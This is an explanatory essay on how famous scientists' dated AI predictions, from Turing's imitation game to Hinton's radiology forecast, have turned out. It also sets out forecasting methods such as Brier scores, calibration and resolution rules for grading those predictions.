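# How eminent scientists' public AI predictions have turned out, and how much weight to give them

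## Public AI predictions and how forecasts are judged

Public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are statements scientists make in print, on stage or in interviews about what machines will be able to do or how they will affect society. Researchers have made them since 1950, usually with a date but seldom with a probability. Many of those dates have passed, so readers can compare what famous scientists said with what happened and judge how much weight to give their next prediction. The methods for doing this come from forecasting research, which developed around weather forecasts and political judgement.

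In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The ten-year deadline passed only recently. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody pushed back. Gans found the argument compelling.

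In the same month, that listener could have heard the opposite forecast at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital predicted there that AI would strengthen the profession and would not make radiologists obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) reports that three days later a panel at the meeting split over whether computers could replace radiologists in 20 years. Advice to trust the expert was therefore no help by itself, because Hinton was an expert on the software and Dreyer on the job.

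### Who counts as eminent

An eminent researcher here is a scientist who has won a Turing Award, a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal (a top prize in mathematics), has founded a research field, or heads a major laboratory and has a research record of their own. The Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, covers all of computer science, so its winners may know little about AI. The latest went to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard for founding quantum information science, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Commentators and executives without research of their own do not meet this definition and are included only for comparison.

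Scientists often win their prizes after making the predictions being judged. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made a famous set of forecasts in 1957. They shared the Turing Award in 1975, and Simon won the economics Nobel in 1978, as the blog Conversable Economist (2020) notes. Hinton won his Nobel in 2024. All three count as eminent at the time of their predictions because of their founding roles, but a list drawn from today's laureates would still involve some hindsight, because a scientist who was confident about a line of research is more likely to have won a prize if that research later flourished.

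### Four kinds of prediction

Predicted dates for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, attract the most attention and are the hardest to compare. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that forecasters often have different events in mind. The researcher Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a system that processes information on roughly human principles, whatever its abilities. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Even forecasters who share a definition and hold the same belief can give dates decades apart, because one names the year in which the event becomes more likely than not and another the year in which it seems almost certain.

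A dated capability prediction is narrower because it names a task and a deadline. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version of their 1957 address, Simon and Newell (1958) forecast that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition. Anyone can check that forecast by looking up who holds the title. They also forecast that a computer would write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value, which is harder to check because someone must first decide which critics count and how many must accept it.

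Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Whether predictions of social effects like this one come true depends on law, prices and demand as well as on what the technology can do. In radiology, for example, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. That rule would still apply even if software could read images flawlessly.

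Finally, some scientists claim that machines will never do a certain thing, or cannot do it with present methods. One clear counterexample refutes such a claim of impossibility, but waiting can never confirm it unless the speaker adds a date.

A single remark can combine a prediction with a prescription. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his prescription that medical schools should stop training people for the job. Gans places the prediction within Hinton's expertise but finds that many of the factors behind the prescription lie outside it. A listener might reasonably have given the two very different weight.

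Forecasters call deciding whether a prediction came true "resolution", and they set the rule for it in advance. Hinton's remark shows why. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a commenter turned it into a test of whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, legal requirements aside. Hinton later said he had been speaking purely about image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, so a program might pass his test and fail the commenter's. People can also judge their own predictions generously. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange about the source of the chess forecast, Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology".

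### Probabilities, base rates and log-odds

A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a deadline, for instance a 70% chance that a program will pass a given examination by 2030. Forecasters usually start with the base rate, the frequency with which events of the same kind happen. For a ten-year capability prediction, that could be the share of earlier ten-year capability predictions that came true on time. Forecasters have some freedom in choosing the comparison group, which is a reason for caution when someone quotes a base rate with great confidence. Predictions by the people who built a technology, for example, may have a different record from predictions in general.

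New evidence then moves the starting figure, and the arithmetic is easiest in log-odds because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so 50% corresponds to 0, 90% to 2.2, 99% to 4.6 and 10% to −2.2.

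Suppose a listener gives an event a 10% chance, an invented figure, and then hears a scientist announce that it is coming. The listener judges that the scientist would be three times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. Adding its natural logarithm, 1.1, raises the listener's log odds from −2.2 to −1.1, which is a 25% chance. A second scientist with the same ratio and separate grounds would raise the log odds to 0, which is 50%.

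If both scientists have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues, the second statement adds little, and a listener who adds the full 1.1 again counts one piece of evidence twice. The silence of Sutton and Bengio on that stage in Toronto raises the same difficulty. The update also depends entirely on the likelihood ratio. If a scientist would have made the announcement just as confidently whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the listener should stay at 10%, however distinguished the speaker.

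### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

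The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
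|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Published scores do not all use this scale. Some authors double the Brier score, as Brier did, and others reverse its sign so that higher scores are better.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%, which matters for claims of impossibility. Taken literally, such a claim is a forecast of 0%. If the event then happens, the Brier score is 1, barely worse than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%, while the logarithmic score rises from 4.61 to infinity, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends the infinite penalty with the example of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can't bet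 again. The penalty is fair to somebody who writes down 0%, but harsher on a scientist who said "never" in an interview and might have settled for 2% if pressed. The Brier score is safer when the scorer has had to infer a probability from somebody's words.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such rules as an encouragement to careful assessment and honesty. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

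p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when q equals p. Someone who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. But the incentive to be honest depends on the reward. MacKay warns that a prize for first place destroys it, because contestants who are slightly behind near the end do better by gambling on extreme forecasts. No scoring rule applies to a scientist speaking on stage. If audiences remember the bold predictions that came true and forget the rest, a speaker's confident tone is a poor guide to the probability they believe.

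Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about four in five of them occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives five of the events an 80% chance, and four of those happen, and gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of those happens. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.16, because they also separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. Neither skill can be measured in a person who has only three predictions on record and gave no probabilities for them.

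### Luck, and the need for a comparison

When a perfect forecaster gives events an 80% chance, one in five of them doesn't happen. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The exception is a prediction stated as certain, which a single failure refutes, though the speaker may still be a good judge of other things.

MacKay calculates how many questions it takes to tell skill from luck. In a series of events that each have a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25 every time, where lower is better. A rival whose forecasts are always ten percentage points off scores 0.16 or 0.36, which averages 0.26. The rival is only 0.01 worse on average, but luck moves the rival's score on each question by 0.1 in either direction. The chance that the worse forecaster comes out ahead is 50% on one question, about 16% after 100 questions and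 about 2% after 400. Few scientists make 100 checkable predictions in a lifetime.

Picking out the best performer from a large group makes forecasting skill even harder to judge. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests in which 300 people answer 100 questions. When the contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers and so got similar scores, while a few of the many weaker ones happened to err toward the actual outcomes. The effect shrinks when no contestant is close to perfect, and Aldous concedes that real contestants, who share evidence, also share mistakes. Still, a researcher famous for one daring prediction that came true, among hundreds who made daring predictions, is much like the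 winner of such a contest.

A Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who knows only that frequency and uses it as the forecast every day scores 0.25. Where it rains one day in ten, the same method scores 0.09. A score of 0.12 is therefore good in the first town but worse than the baseline in the second. For AI, two simple baselines are "no change", which assumes that machines will not do by the deadline anything they cannot do today, and trend extrapolation, which extends a measured curve such as falling error rates. The two can lead to different forecasts. In 2016 "no change" pointed to steady employment for radiologists, while the trend in image recognition pointed towards Hinton's prediction. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic told the RSNA panel that computers already surpassed people at image recognition in some cases.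 An expert earns credit for being more accurate than the better of these two baselines.

### Superforecasters, surveys and platforms

Much of the modern work goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and then waited for the outcomes (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Forecasting tournaments followed, in which all contestants give probabilities for the same dated questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments. In the original programme, the organisers grouped each year's top performers into elite teams. This selection assumes that a high place reflects ability more than luck, which Aldous thinks deserves scrutiny. The natural check is whether the people selected stay accurate on new questions in later years.

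An expert survey asks many domain experts the same questions, where a domain expert is anyone who works in the field, well known or not. It typically asks for the probability of an event by a given year, or the year by which the event is as likely as not. The answers are therefore less vague than public predictions, and they include the views of researchers who would never have volunteered a prediction. But respondents may still understand the question differently. AI Impacts observes that Wang and Nilsson interpreted "human-level" differently, and that this emerged only because an interviewer gave them room to elaborate, which they would not have had in a short questionnaire.

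Forecasting platforms are websites, such as Good Judgment Open, where anyone can post probabilities on dated questions and revise them as news comes in. The site resolves each question and scores the users. Many platforms also publish an aggregate forecast, which combines all users' forecasts into one figure. In a ranking of 200 forecasters on ten questions, the top three places may owe as much to luck as to skill, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). Users also choose which questions to answer, and those who answer only easy ones get misleadingly good Brier scores. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each forecast's score with the average score on the same question. Another remedy is to score users who skip a question as if they had given the community's median forecast, so that skipping neither helps nor hurts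 them relative to the crowd.

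## From a quotation to a score

Forecasting platforms set the question, deadline and resolution rule before anyone answers. Someone scoring a scientist's remark has to reconstruct these afterwards, usually knowing how things turned out. Most of the judgement goes into the steps before computing the score, which are to find the original source, read the passage around the quotation, decide what event would make the claim true, set the deadline, assign a probability if the speaker gave none, and resolve the claim.

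### Finding the source

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, may never have made one of the field's most repeated failed predictions. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about the Stanford robot Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". No such machine existed in 1978, so the quotation looks easy to score as a failed prediction.

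Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives several reasons to doubt the quotation. According to two histories of AI, Minsky denied it when he saw it in print and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He added that Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers at the time and never gave Darrach a demonstration. The article also misspells Shakey's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

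Minsky's denial carries some weight because he made it before the prediction could fail. His later account of what he had believed in 1970 is weaker evidence. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981. Darrach wrote that he had checked the timetable with other researchers and that many of them asked for 15 years. The quotation remains in dispute, so a scorer should leave it out. Minsky's own writing is a better source for his views. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

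### Reading the passage

Herbert Simon's best-known prediction is genuine, but people usually quote only part of it. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the full passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, Simon was asking which jobs people would hold in 1980. He answered using comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work where its lead over the other is greatest or its lag is smallest. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve dealing with rough, irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in some face-to-face services.

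Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant anything like human-level AI. That is probably too generous. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do all human work and that people would still have jobs, because comparative advantage exists even when one party is better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still does well to hire one. Simon's passage therefore contains two predictions. The technical one, that machines would be capable of any human work by 1980, is as bold as it sounds, and it failed. The economic one, that people would still be doing manual and service work in 1980, was correct but not hard to get right. Someone who reads only the famous words might wrongly conclude that Simon predicted the end of human employment.

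### Fixing the target and the deadline

In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of "the code". jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, graded this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. A reader replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code, but after looking at the transcript guessed that Amodei had meant something like 90% of economically useful code. jessicata thought that code actually merged at particular big technology companies was a closer reading. Another reader linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Amodei's own company. The verdict may well be the same on every reading, but nobody had agreed on a measure before the deadline, and the grader's choice of measure afterwards can often determine the verdict.

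Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, advise reducing every prediction to something observable, without weakening or strengthening it to suit one's own side. Their treatment of the philosopher John Lucas shows how hard that is. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a formal system cannot prove. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the milder claim that programmers of advanced AI will have to deal with the issue of self-reference. That suited their aim of getting useful predictions out of the literature, but it would be far too lenient for scoring Lucas, because it turns a bold claim into a safe one. To judge a person, the scorer has to keep the claim as strong as the person made it.

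Other, more ordinary mistakes involve deadlines. jessicata's list first gave 2035 as the deadline for the research group Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in a decade. A reader pointed out that the decade would begin only when AI became powerful enough to transform the economy, and jessicata replaced the entry. Another forecaster on the list wrote that his deadline, 1 February 2026, had not passed yet. He also quoted his original post, where he had given a probability of about 75%, which the list had left out.

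Many speakers give a range or say "within" some number of years. For scoring, the deadline is the outer limit. Geoffrey Hinton said AI would overtake radiologists within five years but allowed that it might take ten, so his deadline was ten years away.

### Assigning a probability

Simon and Allen Newell's 1957 forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years had a clear target and deadline. It failed, since the champion in 1967 was Tigran Petrosian. But Simon and Newell gave no probability, so the scorer has to supply one. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 0 when the predicted event doesn't happen. Reading their claim as 90% gives a score of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and reading it as 60% gives (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, less than half the penalty for the same failure. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster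 gets by always saying 50%.

If the forecast had come true, the scores would have been 0.01 at 90% and 0.16 at 60%, so the 90% reading would have given the better score. For a speaker whose claims come true a fraction h of the time, the average score is 0.81 − 0.80h at 90% and 0.36 − 0.20h at 60%. The two are equal when h is 0.75. Reading every speaker as 90% confident rather than 60% therefore improves the scores of those who are right more than 75% of the time and worsens the scores of those who are right less often.

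The confidence assigned to forecasts can also change the verdict on a whole book. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* was among the most respected works of professional futurism. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* cites a 2002 assessment that judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90–95% confident and found them grossly overconfident. At 90% confidence, their average Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. At 60%, it would be 0.27, only slightly worse. Karnofsky concludes more mildly that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but sometimes present them with great confidence.

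Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, considers Brier scores inappropriate for claims of this kind. The objection is sound if the scorer publishes a single score, because readers will mistake a guess for a measurement. Publishing a score for each of two stated interpretations answers most of the objection. If a scientist scores worse than 0.25 on both, that result does not depend on how the scorer interpreted the tone of a remark.

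### Late events and open deadlines

A prediction that misses by one year gets the same Brier score as one that misses by forty. For dates, we can also measure the error in years, or the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait. Suppose one scientist predicts an event in ten years and it takes 15, while another predicts 50 years and it takes 55. Both are off by five years, but the first wait was 1.5 times as long as predicted and the second only 1.1 times. The error in years matters more for planning, while the ratio compares short and long forecasts more fairly. Some forecasters use ratios themselves. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years.

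If a predicted event has not happened yet, the final error of the prediction is unknown. If somebody predicted in 2000 that a machine would arrive in 2020, and it has not arrived by December 2026, the prediction is at least six years out, and the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is at least 1.3. Statisticians call such observations censored. An average that includes only events that have happened leaves out these cases, which may include the worst misses.

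Deadlines that have not yet passed can also distort a record, even when every verdict is correct. Suppose an optimist said in 2022 that a machine would do a certain task by the end of 2030. That prediction could come true in 2026, but it cannot fail until the deadline passes. The reverse holds for a sceptic who said that no machine would do it by then. A scorer who counts each claim as soon as the answer is known will therefore count the optimists' successes and the sceptics' failures first. The remedy is to wait for the deadline in both cases and list early results separately. This delays the score, which is a drawback when AI is advancing quickly.

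### How earlier projects chose and graded claims

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, had Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter search the literature for AI predictions. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if the forecaster gave probabilities, and the median if a source reported several experts' answers. He left dates for partial or superhuman AI unchanged, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common. For phrases like "within thirty years", he read extracts of the source to decide whether the speaker meant a range or an end date.

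AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later clean-up, in which AI Impacts removed survey results, duplicates, predictions repeated by the same person within ten years, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some that appeared to have been collected in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Its staff objected that Armstrong's rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart. They instead recorded the earliest year by which each speaker implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year at which the speaker implied that it was still unlikely. They acknowledge that this rule has odd results, such as recording a prediction of 3000 for someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000.

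The choice of rule made little difference to the typical forecast. Armstrong's median year was 2030 both before and after the clean-up, and AI Impacts' two medians were 2037 and 2033. The choice can matter a great deal for an individual, though, as the 100-year example shows. The dataset is also more a record of what people predicted than of how accurate they were, since only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote and most of the others were still open.

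A labelling mistake did more harm than any of these rules. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that showed whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which could mean either an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman's reliance on experts. As a result, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding between the co-authors. Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

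Arb Research, a consultancy, both collected predictions and graded their outcomes. Karnofsky commissioned it to score the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction. None of them was an eminent AI researcher, but they suited a test of method because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than for correct predictions. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and extracted the predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. Graders sorted the predictions into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. They also rated each one's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky chose not to have anyone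 estimate how confident the writers had been.

The table gives the results for predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses and ambiguous cases, but the last column counts them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Share right, middle group left out | Share right, middle group counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44% | 35% |
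| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky considers this record "fine" overall, with Asimov's impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, though he concedes that there is no clear benchmark for such a judgement. The difficulty ratings, which were supposed to help, produced a strange pattern. Asimov was right on 48% of his difficult predictions and Clarke on 58%, and both did better on these than on their predictions as a whole. Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right. The numbers are small, so the pattern may be chance. Hindsight could also explain it, if graders were more willing to call a prediction prescient when they knew it had come true. Karnofsky disputes some ratings, including a lower difficulty score that Arb gave on review to one of Clarke's predictions about communications satellites.

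Few of the predictions were precise. Of the 458 in the table, only 25 were difficult, concerned what technology could do and had a definite date. Arb published its gradings and offered readers $5 for every cell they got it to correct, a cheap safeguard that other projects could copy.

### Grading with language models

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. Spicer, of the group Sage, tested whether language models could take over the extraction and grading. He gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 across runs, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. The reasoning model o1 varied less, finding 12 to 17.

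In a run that Spicer considers representative, the models' list matched ten of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of those ten the same score. Some of the gaps were harmless, since the model had probably merged two predictions about space with similar ones. The models graded more harshly than Arb at first, and Spicer adjusted his instructions several times to bring their scores closer to Arb's. Agreement on one article after these adjustments is weak evidence of accuracy on the next, and Arb's own grades are not definitive.

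Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran a much larger test on easier material. Their system wrote 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025, most of them about politics, economics and law, and resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also answered the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A human forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have annulled because the required data did not exist. The human check took an average of 13 minutes per question, so automating the work saves considerable time.

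The missed annulments are a warning for anyone who wants to grade old quotations this way. On its own, Gemini would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because it tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Those questions had precise rules and recent outcomes, which remarks from a stage often lack, so many such remarks should be marked as unscorable. Newer models may be better at looking up what happened, but they still cannot score a claim if the speaker never specified what would make it true. For now, it is sensible to let models search for candidate claims and evidence, and to have a person check the source, the wording and the verdict.

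### Rules for scoring eminent researchers

The records of eminent researchers from 1950 to the present call for one set of rules, applied to successes and failures alike. A claim counts if it meets these conditions:

- The speaker was already an eminent researcher at the time.
- The words come from the speaker's own writing, a recording, a transcript, or a report that the speaker did not dispute.
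- The speaker said that something observable will or will not happen. "May" and "could" are not enough, which rules out Minsky's remark in 1961 that machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime.
- The claim has a date or a time span. A range ends with its last year, and "a generation" means 30 years.
- The speaker had not made the same claim in the previous ten years. A new date for the same event is a revision, not a fresh prediction.

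Each claim is judged right, partly right, wrong, open or unscorable, based on the plain meaning of the words when the speaker used them. If the predicted event happens after the deadline, the claim is wrong, and the delay is noted. A claim stays open until its deadline, even if the event has already happened or the speaker has conceded. The hit rate excludes "never" claims that have no date.

If the speaker gave a probability, the Brier score uses it. Otherwise, the claim gets two Brier scores, one assuming a probability of 90% and the other 60%. Partly right claims get no Brier score, and any hit rate is given both without those claims and with them counted as wrong. A correct prediction that something will *not* happen earns less credit than a correct prediction that it will, because the baseline of always predicting "no change" would also have been right.

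Fame can still influence the grader. Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them or, if that isn't possible, asking whether they would be as convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. Similarly, a laureate's near miss is wrong if it would count as wrong coming from an unknown graduate student.

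## Predictions from 1950 to 2000 and their outcomes

Almost all the predictions with a target date that eminent researchers made about AI before 2000 came from about half a dozen people between 1950 and 1970. Every one of their forecasts of AI progress was off by more than twenty years. Forecasts of computing hardware were much more accurate. So were the doubters' predictions, although those were easier to get right.

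### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage could play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

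Turing got the storage figure from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and assumed people use only a small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. He also thought existing machines were probably fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was programming them. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people working for fifty years would write about 10⁹ digits. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, which is a reason to read his confidence in the forecast as nearer 60% than 90%.

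By 2000 conversation was still an obstacle but storage was not, since the hard disk of an ordinary home computer held many times 125 megabytes. Early that year Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual version of Turing's test. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reports that the judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. Some judges also mistook human contestants for computers. The philosopher James Moor, who coordinated the event, told the newspaper it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled someone in five minutes. In *The status and future of the Turing test*, Moor (2001) concluded that the contest had disconfirmed Turing's prediction.

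Armstrong and Sotala summarise Turing's claim as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which omits the test length and pass mark he specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes his specific prediction from the test itself, in which both can vary. His pass mark was fairly low, since the machine had to fool the interrogator only 30% of the time, while researchers now usually require 50%.

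Several programs seem to have cleared the lower mark. PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, Cleverbot did better in 2011, and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discounts all three because the trials were too small to show much about an average interrogator. The 2008 Loebner contest was also too small. Its best program fooled 3 of 12 judges, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, and one more would have taken it past the mark, to 33%.

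Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing, settled whether a machine could pass Turing's test. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 126 psychology students and 158 online workers play 1,023 five-minute games. In each game, an interrogator questioned one human and one machine, then judged which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56%. With only minimal instructions, the two models scored 36% and 38%. Both scores are below the 50% standard but above Turing's 30%, although among the students alone both models were slightly below 30%. In a later round of fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 scored 59% and LLaMa again scored 56%.

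GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, so Turing's prediction took about 75 years to come true, rather than the 50 he expected. The date would be slightly earlier if an easier version of the game counted. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that some versions of GPT-4 reached the 30% mark when the interrogator had no human witness to compare with the machine.

The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which follows simple rules, won 23% of its games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, only seven points short of Turing's mark. Some players chose it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, a judgment few people would have made in 2000. Even so, how close a program comes to Turing's mark depends on who is judging. With ordinary members of the public as judges, the programs of 2000 might have come closer than the Dartmouth figures suggest, but the verdict is still "wrong".

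Turing's storage estimate was further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. A much smaller model might also reach 30%, so this is an upper limit on his error. He was also wrong about speed, because a model of that size does hundreds of billions of calculations for each word, which would have taken a 1950 machine years. His suggestion that people should teach the machine rather than program everything by hand has held up much better than his numerical estimates.

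Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. He didn't say how to measure this, so the prediction can't be scored.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell gave their address on 14 November 1957, so all four of their ten-year predictions were due by November 1967. The Conversable Economist's extracts show that they had some evidence: a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that played rudimentary chess. They also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

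The chess prediction more or less came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. It took 40 years instead of the predicted 10. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection from someone who read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed because he "knew too much about chess". People who laughed at a failed prediction are more likely to tell the story afterwards than people who accepted it, but his objection makes sense. Simon and Newell knew about programs, and the forecast depended at least as much on how hard chess is.

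Some of their colleagues expected chess research to achieve more than a championship win. According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser, the first AI researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence. The computer that eventually won could do little besides play chess.

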